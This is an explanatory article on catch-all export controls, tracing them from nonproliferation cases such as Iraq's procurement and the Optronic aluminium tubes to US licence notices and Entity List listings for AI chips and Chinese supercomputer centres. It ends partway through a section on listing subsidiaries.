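# Catch-all export controls: from weapons programmes to AI chips

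## Control lists and the clauses that cover unlisted goods

Catch-all export controls require an exporter to obtain a government licence because of what an item will be used for, or who will use it, even if the item is not on any list of controlled goods. Governments adopted them widely from the early 1990s to stop ordinary industrial products reaching nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. They supplement the older and more common list-based controls, under which a government publishes a list of sensitive products and requires a licence to export them. Most of the products concerned are "dual-use", meaning they have both civil and military applications, such as a pump, a machine tool, or a chemical used to make both pesticides and nerve gas. In recent years the United States and some other governments have also applied catch-all controls to the chips that train and run artificial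 intelligence.

### How a control list works, and where it leaks

A control list describes goods by their measurable characteristics. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of states that coordinates nuclear-related export controls, keeps such a list for dual-use goods, which the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) reproduces. One entry covers aluminium alloys that are capable of an ultimate tensile strength (the pull at which they break) of 460 megapascals or more at 20 °C and that come as tubes or solid cylinders with an outside diameter above 75 mm. An exporter checks the product's data sheet against the entry and applies for a licence if the product meets both conditions. Officials then consider whether the goods suit the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing.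 If the product fails either condition, the list does not require a licence and the exporter may ship.

With such a description, exporters need not guess at anybody's intentions, customs officers can check a shipment against it, and firms in different countries can work from the same numbers. But a careful buyer can also use it to order goods that it doesn't cover. For example, the entry does not cover a tube of the strongest aluminium with a diameter of 74 mm, or a much wider tube of weaker metal.

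Governments can move the threshold, but they cannot abolish it. In June 2002 the Australia Group, the NSG's counterpart for chemical and biological weapons, lowered its limit for fermenters, the vessels in which laboratories and factories grow micro-organisms, from 100 litres to 20. The change brought 90-litre fermenters under control, but a buyer willing to use several 19-litre vessels instead was unaffected. Each reduction also brings more breweries, vaccine makers and university laboratories into the licensing process, so list-makers eventually stop lowering the limit.

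Ordering just under a threshold is the simplest way to evade a control list. Michael Rietz, a German lawyer who defended company directors accused of illegal exports to Iraq, described others in *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (2002). Buyers sought a product different from the listed one and converted it at great expense, or divided a suspicious order into so many small lots that no single delivery reached the control threshold. Iraq also disguised the purpose of its orders. According to *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a collection of case studies, when Iraq wanted parts for 50 prototype centrifuges, it sent drawings of individual components to four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. It had bought machine tools from some of these firms, and it requested the components as samples to check a tool's output.

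List-makers have tried to close such gaps in the lists themselves. The NSG and Australia Group texts both extend control to an unlisted product whose principal element is a listed component that a buyer could feasibly remove. The Australia Group also controls whole plants designed to make a listed chemical or a weapons agent. Courts have also read lists broadly. In 1998 a Stuttgart court convicted a man who had sent Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory scoops, the small tubes that draw gas out of a centrifuge. He had shipped them before they were bent for installation, and the court rejected the defence's argument that an unfinished part was not the listed part. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* quotes the note to the German list on which the court relied. The note covered special components of listed products, but only those "specifically designed for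 these products" and usable in nothing else, so the court's reasoning does not extend to goods with many ordinary uses.

Lists also lag behind technology. The Australia Group meets at most twice a year and decides by consensus. Brockmann, in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), notes that outside observers blame this for slow controls on emerging technologies. He adds that, under any procedure, nobody can be sure which characteristics belong in a list entry while a technology is still developing quickly.

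### From Iraq and Rabta to a general clause

Governments first responded to Iraq's purchases by writing more control lists. In 1984 a UN mission found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and there was clear evidence that it had acquired many of the materials through legitimate trade. That April, several governments began to require licences for exports of certain chemicals, but buyers exploited the differences between their rules. Australia proposed harmonising the rules, and fifteen of the governments met in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Romania National Agency for Export Controls' *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005). That meeting led to the Australia Group's common control lists.

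Libya's plant at Rabta showed the limits of this approach. In the late 1980s it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons facility there, and governments tightened their controls considerably. Rietz's "classic case" of the dual-use problem is similar, a pesticide plant that later turns out to be a poison gas factory. Much of what goes into such a plant is simply chemical engineering equipment, so an official who sees only the equipment has little evidence of what the plant will make.

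The discoveries in Iraq around the 1991 Gulf War added nuclear and missile cases. exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform* describes how Iraq bought part of a German maker of flow-forming machines in 1987, and how the firm then supplied equipment, components and expertise to Iraq's missile and centrifuge programmes. Governments again lengthened the control lists. The NSG had controlled mainly specifically nuclear items until its regime for dual-use goods, which covered some 65 items, took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Meanwhile, several governments put a different kind of rule into national law.

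The United States adopted catch-all controls early, through the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which the administration of George H. W. Bush announced in December 1990. The Commerce Department issued the main rules in 1991. They required a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods when the exporter knew that the goods were for a chemical weapons, biological weapons or missile project, or when the Department informed the exporter that a licence was necessary. US nuclear export rules already contained a comparable test. The initiative extended it to these other weapons and made it a general feature of US export controls.

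Germany had more to fix, since its companies had been prominent among Iraq's suppliers, and it tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992. Rietz recalls that many prosecutions from the earlier period collapsed or ended in minor penalties because the legal framework had been so weak. German law presumes freedom to export, and an exporter who meets the conditions has an enforceable claim to a permit, so officials needed a specific legal basis to stop an unlisted product. The general clause provided that basis. In Rietz's account, it required approval for any product that the exporter knew was being used, or was intended to be used, in weapons production, and it was meant to catch suspicious orders that had been split into harmless-looking lots.

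He also gives figures for the licensing agency, which suggest that earlier scrutiny was thin. About 85 employees used to handle around 100,000 applications a year, or nearly 1,200 each. By 2002 the agency had four times the staff and a quarter as many applications, or about 75 each. Under a general clause, officials receive cases that they cannot settle by reading a specification, and it is hard to see how the old office could have examined them.

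The European Community made the catch-all clause common to its members in December 1994, through Regulation 3381/94. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 19 December 1994* (1994) supplied the accompanying list of controlled goods. Article 4 of the Regulation required a licence for unlisted goods once the authorities had informed the exporter of a possible weapons use, and exporters who were themselves aware of such a use had to tell the authorities. Member states could extend the controls to exporters who only had grounds for suspicion. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that Italy and Latvia require authorisation for unlisted dual-use items on grounds of suspicion alone.

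Many members of the international regimes had used catch-all clauses for years before the regimes adopted them. Japan introduced one in April 2002. In June of that year the Australia Group adopted formal guidelines with a catch-all provision, which it described in *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons* as the first in any regime's public guidelines. Brugger reported in *Australia Group Concludes New Chem-Bio Control Measures* (2002) that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters had prompted members to finish work already under way. A US official told him that the United States and most other participants already had catch-all rules, so the new requirement would mainly bind newer members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted a catch-all provision at its 2004 plenary in Göteborg, according to its *Are there provisions to control items that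 are not listed*.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which coordinates controls on missiles and their components, added a catch-all provision to its guidelines in 2003. In December 2003, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, agreed a statement on unlisted dual-use items for military use in countries under arms embargo. The UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution obliges every state to maintain effective export controls, including controls on end users, but does not explicitly require a catch-all clause.

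### The wording of the two regime clauses

The Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures* (2002) reproduces the Australia Group text, and the IAEA circular contains the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) text. The operative wording of both is short enough to quote side by side.

| | Australia Group (June 2002) | NSG (2004, in the 2019 text) |
|---|---|---|
| What governments undertake | They "will ensure" that their regulations contain the requirement | They "should ensure" that their legislation contains it |
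| Goods covered | "non-listed items" | "items not listed in the Annex" |
| When a licence is necessary | When the authorities inform the exporter that the items "may be intended, in their entirety or part", for the weapons use | When the items "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part", for the weapons use |
| Weapons use | "in connection with chemical or biological weapons activities" | "in connection with a 'nuclear explosive activity'" |
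| Exporter who already knows | Must notify the authorities, who decide "whether or not it is expedient" to require a licence | No separate provision |

The chief difference is that the Australia Group specifies when the requirement applies to a particular exporter, while the NSG leaves this to each government's "domestic licensing practices". Under the Australia Group text, an exporter who has not been warned and is unaware of any weapons purpose commits no breach by shipping. The NSG text covers items that are or may be for a bomb programme, but does not settle whether the exporter must have known this. A government could meet the NSG standard with a rule based on official notices, a rule based on the exporter's knowledge, or a stricter rule than either.

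The Australia Group clause also sets different standards of proof for officials and exporters. Officials may act when goods "may be intended" for weapons, but an exporter has a duty only when it is aware that the goods "are intended" to contribute to weapons activity. That duty is to report to officials, who then decide whether to require a licence. Companies therefore do not have to act on every rumour about a customer. However, a wide range of cases in which a firm has doubts but no certainty are left to the firm's honesty or the government's alertness. The Italian and Latvian rules on suspicion narrow that range.

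The NSG clause on unlisted goods covers fewer uses than the rules for listed goods. For listed goods, the NSG guidelines tell governments to refuse transfers to non-nuclear-weapon states for either "nuclear explosive activity" or nuclear fuel-cycle work outside international inspection, including enrichment. They also address nuclear terrorism. The clause on unlisted goods mentions only explosive activity, which the guidelines define as work on a nuclear explosive device or its components and subsystems, from research to maintenance. A government that wants to stop unlisted equipment for an uninspected enrichment plant must therefore connect the plant with a bomb or rely on its own law. It can rely on its own law because both regimes let governments control more than the texts require. Neither set of guidelines is legally binding, and they take effect only through national legislation.

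### Five parts of a clause, and one shipment

These clauses and the later chip rules vary in wording, but each has the same five parts. The *item* may be anything or a defined class of goods. The *trigger* is a fact about the exporter, such as having certain knowledge or having received an official notice. The *end use* is the activity that the government wants to keep the item out of, and the *end user* is the person or organisation that will end up with the item. The *duty* that follows is usually to apply for a licence and hold the shipment until the government answers.

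The regime texts define the forbidden activity and name no end users, so the buyer's identity matters as evidence of that activity. But national governments often publish the names of suspect organisations, so an exporter can start by checking the customer. Japan's trade ministry had 80 foreign organisations on such a list before April 2003 and 160 a year later, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Asian Export Control Observer* (2004). In the United States, a foreign party's presence on the Entity List is enough to require a licence for specified exports to it.

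A 2003 shipment of aluminium tubes by Optronic, a company in southern Germany, shows how the parts fit together and how much about each can remain in dispute. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reported that German intelligence alerted the French authorities, and that officials intercepted 214 tubes on a French freighter at the Egyptian port of Damietta that April. Prosecutors alleged that the tubes were bound for North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Optronic's director went on trial in Stuttgart in October, along with two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm.

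The Center for Nonproliferation Studies identified the cargo as 22 tons of 6061-T6 aluminium tubing. Standard handbooks put the tensile strength of this common structural alloy at about 310 megapascals, far below the 460 in the NSG entry. The entry counts the strength an alloy can reach after heat treatment, but "T6" means that the maker has already hardened the metal that way, so further treatment would not bring it up to the threshold. The alloy alone therefore put the tubes outside the NSG's entry for aluminium, whatever their diameter. This is an inference from the metal; DW reported no finding by the court on the point. Prosecutors could in principle have tried the argument that succeeded over the scoops and treated the tubes as unfinished centrifuge parts, but it would have fitted stock tubing badly because the German note covered only components with no other use. Albright, in *North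 Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* (2007), described the tubes North Korea sought as easy to obtain internationally.

A clause on the Australia Group model would have bound Optronic if officials had told it that the tubes might be for a weapons programme, or if it had been aware of such a purpose without being told. DW's account mentions no official warning, so the case is not a proven example of an exporter defying a notice. DW also reports the defence's claim that the Hamburg firm had received initial approval for the shipment and ran into trouble with the authorities only afterwards. Defence lawyers asked the court to stop the trial, alleging entrapment, but the court dismissed the claim as unfounded. If, as the prosecution alleged, the accused declared a false destination to hide the real one, awareness alone would have triggered the clause.

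A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a rotor at more than a thousand revolutions a second. The rotor needs very strong material, but the casing around it doesn't move and can be made of something much weaker, which is why this nuclear case involved an ordinary alloy. Albright, a physicist who has tracked illicit nuclear trade for decades, judged the tubes consistent with the outer casing of a P-2-type centrifuge, a Pakistani design. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought the shipment was enough for a pilot group of about 100 to 200 machines. DW cited experts who expected the centrifuges to produce about 10 kilograms of enriched uranium within two years.

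Albright was much more sceptical about what the purchases proved. US intelligence had concluded in 2002 that North Korea was building a plant able to make material for two or more bombs a year. He found that this conclusion relied heavily on North Korea's attempts to buy thousands of such tubes in Germany and Russia. He thought the tubes alone were no reliable sign that a plant existed, because North Korea might have stockpiled them, bought them for another party, or abandoned a planned expansion. He was right to separate what the tubes could be used for from what buying them proved. But a licensing officer needs less proof than an intelligence analyst. The officer doesn't have to establish that a plant exists, only that the tubes "may be intended" for a weapons programme, and a plausible match with a centrifuge casing does much to show that they may be.

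The paperwork named the Chinese aeronautics industry as the destination, a believable customer for aluminium tube. German authorities thought that a North Korean state company had placed the order, according to OODA Loop's (2003) summary of the charges. The same shipment would have raised no objection if the end user had really been an aircraft factory, and inspecting the tubes could not have shown which customer they were for.

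The director was charged with failing to obtain a government permit, which carried a possible sentence of up to fifteen years. This is typical of catch-all enforcement. The offence is shipping without the licence that the circumstances required, so the state does not have to prove that the goods would have worked in a weapon.

Intelligence and a cooperative port stopped the cargo after the ship had sailed. The clause gave a legal basis for punishment, and perhaps for an earlier refusal, but it did not keep the tubes in Germany. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005) relayed a Japanese newspaper report, attributed to former senior US officials, that North Korea had tried to buy 200 tons of aluminium pipe in Germany and had obtained 150 tons from Russia.

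### Listed chips and the wider sense of "catch-all"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices American exports of dual-use goods. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain a control list and, mostly in Part 744, controls on end uses and end users that descend in part from the 1990–91 initiative. The most powerful AI chips are on the list. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of about 8,000. In October 2023 BIS set 4,800 as the principal threshold for its top category of chips.

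Control lists have long classified computers by speed. The European list of 1994 used "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, its rule combined a test of computing power with a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia, the leading maker, then designed and sold versions for China with connections slow enough to fall outside the rule, much as a weapons buyer could order a fermenter just under the listed limit. BIS rewrote the thresholds a year later.

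Catch-all rules apply to AI chips mainly because some exports of listed chips need no licence under the list, rather than because of gaps in the description of the goods. Under the EAR, the licence requirement depends on both the item and the destination. A chip that needs a licence for China, which is in the EAR's group of arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5), may need none for another country. Suppose a distributor in that other country orders several thousand chips for a data centre. The chips are on the list and their TPP is in the data sheet, but the list requires no licence for the sale. If the distributor intends to send them on to China or make them available to a Chinese military laboratory, only a rule about the end use or end user will cover the sale.

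The term "catch-all" has two senses. In the strict sense, used in the Australia Group and Nuclear Suppliers Group texts, it means a licence requirement for unlisted items. The current European Union dual-use regulation keeps this sense even outside the field of weapons of mass destruction, as in its catch-all controls on unlisted cyber-surveillance items. In the broad sense, the term covers any item that would otherwise need no licence, either because no list describes it or because the list does not restrict it for the destination in question. American chip rules are often catch-all controls only in the broad sense, because they apply the trigger, end use, end user and duty from the nonproliferation clauses to goods that the list already describes.

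The change affects what exporters can tell from the product itself. A metal dealer with an order for 6061 tubing can honestly say that nothing about the product suggested a weapon. A company selling chips well above the TPP threshold knows from their classification that the government considers them sensitive, but it may not know where they will end up or who will use them. The end use is also harder to define, because training a large AI model is lawful commercial work almost everywhere and uses the same chips that a military laboratory would want. A nuclear explosive programme, by contrast, is illicit in nearly every country that might buy the tubes. A catch-all rule for chips has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable customers who are all doing the same ordinary work, so it depends much more on who the end user is.

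## Government notice: letters to companies and the Entity List

The Optronic prosecution depended partly on what the exporter had known about its customer. Officials can avoid that dispute by telling an exporter directly that a sale needs a licence. American exporters call such a message an "is informed" letter. It may go to a single company and need not be disclosed to anyone else. BIS also notifies all exporters at once by publishing entries on the Entity List.

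### From a suspicion to a licence duty

BIS can send such notices about nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes and about military end uses. The nuclear version appears in *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations. BIS must first judge that there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will be used in, or diverted to, a nuclear activity of concern. BIS then tells the exporter that a licence is required, either for a particular export or for specified items going to a certain end user. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give this notice or direct someone else to do so. The notice can be oral at first, but a signed letter must follow within two working days.

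The exporter must then hold the goods and apply for a licence, even if it thinks the customer is harmless. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), if a shipment is already in transit when BIS informs the exporter, the exporter may not proceed any further without a licence.

The evidence threshold for requiring a licence is lower for BIS than for the exporter. If BIS has sent no notice, the exporter needs a licence only when it knows that the item will go to a nuclear activity of concern. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. BIS can require a licence by notice if there is an unacceptable risk, and the regulation does not define how much risk is unacceptable. BIS also does not have to consult the public first or publish its reasons. Under the regulation, the absence of a notice does not excuse an exporter that already has the knowledge.

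Officials can still approve an export after giving notice. When they decide the application in a nuclear case, they consider factors such as whether the buyer has diverted earlier shipments, the assurances offered, and intelligence about the importing country's nuclear intentions. Whether a notice amounts to a ban depends on how officials treat applications.

### The August 2022 notices to Nvidia and AMD

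On 26 August 2022 the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its most powerful data-centre chips to China or Russia. AMD, its main American rival in these chips, received a similar notice. Both companies disclosed the restrictions on 31 August, as Fortune (2022) reported. At the time, the control list did not require a licence to sell such chips to ordinary commercial customers in China.

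WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* reproduces the description of the notice in Nvidia's filing. The notice covered the A100 (then Nvidia's main chip for AI work), its successor the H100, and any system containing either. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The stated reason was that the products might reach a "military end use" or "military end user" in China or Russia. Nvidia said it had no customers in Russia.

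Nvidia's notice was in effect a control-list entry that bound one company. The nuclear provision refers to a particular export or end user, but this notice, issued on the military ground, named no buyer. It covered every customer in two countries and set technical thresholds for chips the company had not yet designed.

Nvidia reported that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD said that the notice covered its MI250 chip and that it expected no material effect on its business. In a second filing, on 1 September, Nvidia reported that the government had allowed it to make the exports it needed to finish developing the H100, and to keep filling orders through its Hong Kong facility for a year.

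About six weeks after the notices, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a public rule. The rule created control-list entries for advanced chips and for computers containing them, and required a licence to export them to China. The bureau would review most applications under a presumption of denial, and it invited comments until 12 December. The new chip entry kept the notices' two-part test, and Nvidia's chips for China, which had slower links, then fell outside it. The notices had been a stopgap that bound the two leading suppliers while officials prepared a rule for everyone.

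### The April 2025 notice on the H20

BIS rewrote its thresholds in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20. Computer Weekly describes it as a downgraded version of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. By Nvidia's published specifications, its TPP was about 2,400, half the list's main threshold. But its memory and its links to other chips were still fast, and both matter a lot when many chips run a large AI model together.

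On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence. According to the company's filing, which TipRanks quotes, the requirement also covered any other Nvidia circuit that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It applied to exports to China and the other countries in Group D:5, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The government's stated reason was the risk of the chips ending up in a supercomputer in China, an end use that BIS had restricted separately since 2022. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

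The notice therefore covered the H20 because of characteristics that the list's main threshold did not measure. A public rule could have done the same, but it would have taken longer, and Nvidia was selling the chip quickly. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the roughly ten weeks of the quarter before the notice arrived. Nvidia could not ship a further $2.5 billion that quarter. It first expected a charge of about $5.5 billion for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers, but eventually recorded $4.5 billion. It had designed the chip to fit American rules for one market, so few other customers wanted it.

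The 2022 restriction had become a public rule, but in 2025 the government instead began to grant licences for the H20. Fortune (2025) dated the first licences to July and reported that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended that month. Nvidia's annual report dates them to August and puts the revenue from licensed sales at about $60 million, little more than one per cent of what the H20 had earned in the ten weeks before the notice. In February 2026 the government also licensed small amounts of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for specific Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned nothing from that programme when it filed its annual report.

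In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would license Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the government had expressed an "expectation" of this share but had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned that any such request could expose it to litigation, perhaps because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Its filings also warned of regulatory scrutiny from Beijing, so American licensing may only partly explain why sales stayed so low.

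### The Entity List as a published notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inform exporters individually or "through amendment to the EAR". Its *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) explains that such amendments take the form of Entity List entries. The Commerce Department created the list in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign buyers with links to weapons programmes. Unlike a letter, which binds only the company that receives it, an entry binds anyone, in the United States or abroad, who sends the listed party goods subject to the EAR.

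Before 2008, BIS could list a party mainly because of weapons-related risks, or because the State Department had already sanctioned it under certain statutes. BIS had used the sanctions ground only once. For other suspects it issued separate general orders, such as one in 2006 against Mayrow General Trading and its associates, and exporters had to find and check these too.

The 2008 rule replaced this patchwork with a much wider ground. The government may now list a foreign party if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The rule's examples, which are not exhaustive, include supporting terrorism and obstructing an end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm where an exported item is and how its owner uses it. The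 conduct need not break any American law or involve American goods.

Several commenters objected when BIS proposed this rule in June 2007. One called the process dubious and the rule imprecise. Another wanted BIS to spare firms that complied with the laws of their own countries, especially in allied states, and a third feared that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. BIS replied that it could not describe every harmful action in advance, and that a standard based on other countries' laws would defeat the rule's purpose. The first point is a fair answer to the demand for a complete list of forbidden conduct, but it does little to help a foreign company know beforehand what it must avoid.

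#### How names go on and come off

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by Commerce, decides which names go on the Entity List and which come off. State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury also have seats. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the committee adds a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove or modify an entry. A single department can therefore block a removal, but it cannot block an addition by its vote alone. A department that loses a vote can take the matter to more senior officials.

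A listed party can ask in writing to be removed, but it cannot appeal the committee's decision within the department, even to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export-control decisions from the usual provisions for judicial review of federal agencies, so a company has only narrow grounds for going to court.

Each Entity List entry states which items need a licence and how officials will review applications, usually with a policy of denial but sometimes case by case. The licence requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user. It can cover all items subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that would need no licence for an unlisted party in the same city. Unlike a letter, the 2015 notice let shipments already on board a carrier continue to their destination.

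The same notice removed a name that had caused trouble for the wrong company. In December 2013 BIS had listed "SATCO GmbH" of Bremen as part of a procurement ring. A different firm called SATCO GmbH lost business because exporters checked the name, as the list requires, and it applied for removal. The committee found that no company of that name legally existed in Bremen and had no evidence that the ring was still using the name, so it deleted the entry after fourteen months.

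### The supercomputer listings of 2015

The Entity List was first aimed at nuclear weapons and later at computing, and a notice of 18 February 2015 concerned both. In it, BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had built two machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, with American processors and boards. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, used Intel processors and was then the fastest in the world by the Top500 ranking. The US government believed that both machines were in use for "nuclear explosive activities", a category that includes research on and design of nuclear explosive devices.

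Weapons designers can use supercomputers to simulate an explosion when they cannot, or do not want to, test a device. The same machine can run weather models, so a product description could not have separated the two uses. BIS instead named the places that housed the machines and the university that built them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its public reasons in a few sentences and published no evidence for them. It relied on the broad 2008 ground for listing, which it also used in the same notice to list a tyre trader in the United Arab Emirates for supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. The four Chinese institutions needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, but officials would consider their applications case by case, whereas the tyre trader faced a presumption of denial.

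Intel said in April 2015 that the Commerce Department had sent it a private letter in August 2014, about six months before the public listing, requiring a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied for a licence, and the department refused. The listing then extended the requirement to every other supplier. Many people in the supercomputing business learned of either the letter or the listing only when the trade press reported the story that April.

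China turned to its own chips. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new machine in Wuxi with Chinese-designed processors, took first place in the Top500 ranking at about 93 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. NUDT also developed an accelerator, Matrix-2000, to replace the Xeon Phi parts in Tianhe-2. The upgraded machine appeared in the ranking in 2018 at about 61 petaflops, still with its older Intel Xeon processors.

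The TaihuLight project must already have been well under way at the time of the listing, because the computer appeared only sixteen months later, too soon to design a new processor and build a record-breaking machine around it. The dates therefore do not support the strong form of the claim, which some people have drawn from TaihuLight, that the listing backfired. The listing may have strengthened the case for such projects inside China and brought them more money. It does seem to have delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2, which NUDT had planned for about 2015, but it failed to keep China from having very fast computers.

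In June 2019 BIS listed five more organisations over their work on exascale computers, which perform at least a thousand petaflops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the leaders of that effort. According to the notice, Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers, and a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. In April 2021 BIS added four more supercomputing centres, including the one in Wuxi, and three organisations that design chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). The first listing had cut supercomputer builders off from American processors, and BIS aimed the 2021 entries partly at Chinese firms that could supply replacements. In October 2022 it extended the requirements for 28 listed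 Chinese organisations, including the original four, to more goods made outside the United States.

### Speed and certainty, at a price

The best argument for notice is that it is quick and gives the buyer no warning. BIS defended its refusal to consult the public on the 2015 listings on the grounds that a buyer who reads a proposal can hurry its purchases or set up new names and addresses before the rule takes effect. A letter leaves even less time, since it can take effect on the day of a telephone call. Notices can also lead to a general rule that other companies can read and comment on, as those of 2022 did.

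Exporters also gain from the certainty of a letter or a list of names, because without one they must judge for themselves whether a Chinese university does military work, and could judge wrongly in either direction. During the 2007 consultation on widening the Entity List, one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that new entries caused little disruption to company screening, and contrasted them with a recent rule that made firms judge whether a Chinese customer had a military use in mind. In the 2022 rule, BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses, and so weakens controls that depend on what the exporter knows. BIS used the same rule to inform all US persons at once that certain support for advanced chip production in China needs a licence, even if they cannot determine what the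 chips are for.

Only companies that receive the notice have this certainty. The public learned of the Nvidia letters because listed companies must disclose large losses to shareholders. A privately held supplier with the same letter might never mention it, and a competitor without one could keep selling a similar chip until BIS wrote to it too. Outsiders cannot count the letters in force or check whether officials treat rival firms alike.

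Listed companies also cannot easily test the reasons, because much of the committee's evidence is intelligence and they see little of it. One participant in the 2007 consultation, a former government employee who had worked on licence reviews, said that much of this material was outdated or of poor quality, and proposed that the committee use only intelligence that was no more than two years old and that the Director of National Intelligence had certified. BIS declined, saying that a fixed rule might exclude reliable information. That is probably true of the age limit, since an old report about who owns a factory may still be correct. But the refusal left the committee as the only judge of its own evidence, and the SATCO entry shows that it can make mistakes that a search of a company register would have caught.

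Officials can also withdraw a notice as quickly as they issue it, which makes it useful in negotiations. On 29 May 2025 Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, received a letter restricting its sales to China. The department rescinded the restriction on 2 July, according to the company, while Washington and Beijing were carrying out a trade understanding that also covered Chinese rare earth exports. If the software had posed an unacceptable risk in May, it is hard to see what had changed about the software or its users by July. The 15 per cent arrangement for the H20 raises a similar doubt, because paying the US Treasury does not keep a chip out of a military supercomputer.

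The Entity List gives stronger evidence, because anyone can check what BIS has published. According to a Reuters report carried by the Malay Mail (2026), by June 2026 the government had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Two people familiar with the matter said that officials had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The interagency committee had already approved listings that the department did not publish. A Chinese account of the same report, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), adds that these included many companies in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI model development. It also relays one source's claim that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies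 since late 2025.

The evidence for the motive comes from anonymous sources. BIS did not address the report directly and said that it used many tools, including the list, every day. The gap also doesn't prove that American suppliers were free to deal with all these companies, because BIS could have sent the suppliers private letters without outsiders knowing. Still, if the report is right, the voting rules offer less protection than they seem to. They make it easy to add a name and hard to remove one, but the department can hold up a listing after the vote by not publishing it. One source told Reuters that companies flagged but not listed had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. An exporter who checked the list before selling to such a company would not have found its name.

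Defenders of this restraint can reply that the 2008 ground expressly includes foreign policy interests, and that calm relations with China are one of them. China's government wants fewer listings for its own reasons. In *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. Postponing a listing for the sake of trade talks gives that accusation some support, and makes it harder to persuade allies, whose firms also have to comply, that the next listing is purely a matter of security.

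Both governments have since traded such measures openly. In November 2026 the United States extended its suspension of a rule that applied listings to subsidiaries. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China extended for two months its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities and of measures against another 11 companies. Later that month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) named Entity List designations among the possible consequences for foreigners who help evade its new chip rules.

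## Reaching companies the list does not name

A listed company can get around the list by buying through a subsidiary, setting up a new company or using another name, much as a buyer can avoid a technical threshold by ordering goods just below it. BIS has tried several remedies. It suspended the broadest, a rule on ownership, for the sake of the trade truce with China.

### Listing subsidiaries one at a time

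Until September 2025, an Entity List entry covered a company's branches in the same country, because a branch has no legal existence apart from the company. It did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. In an example BIS gave in the Federal Register (2025), an exporter could supply a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia without an Entity List licence, provided there was no information that the goods were for the listed company.

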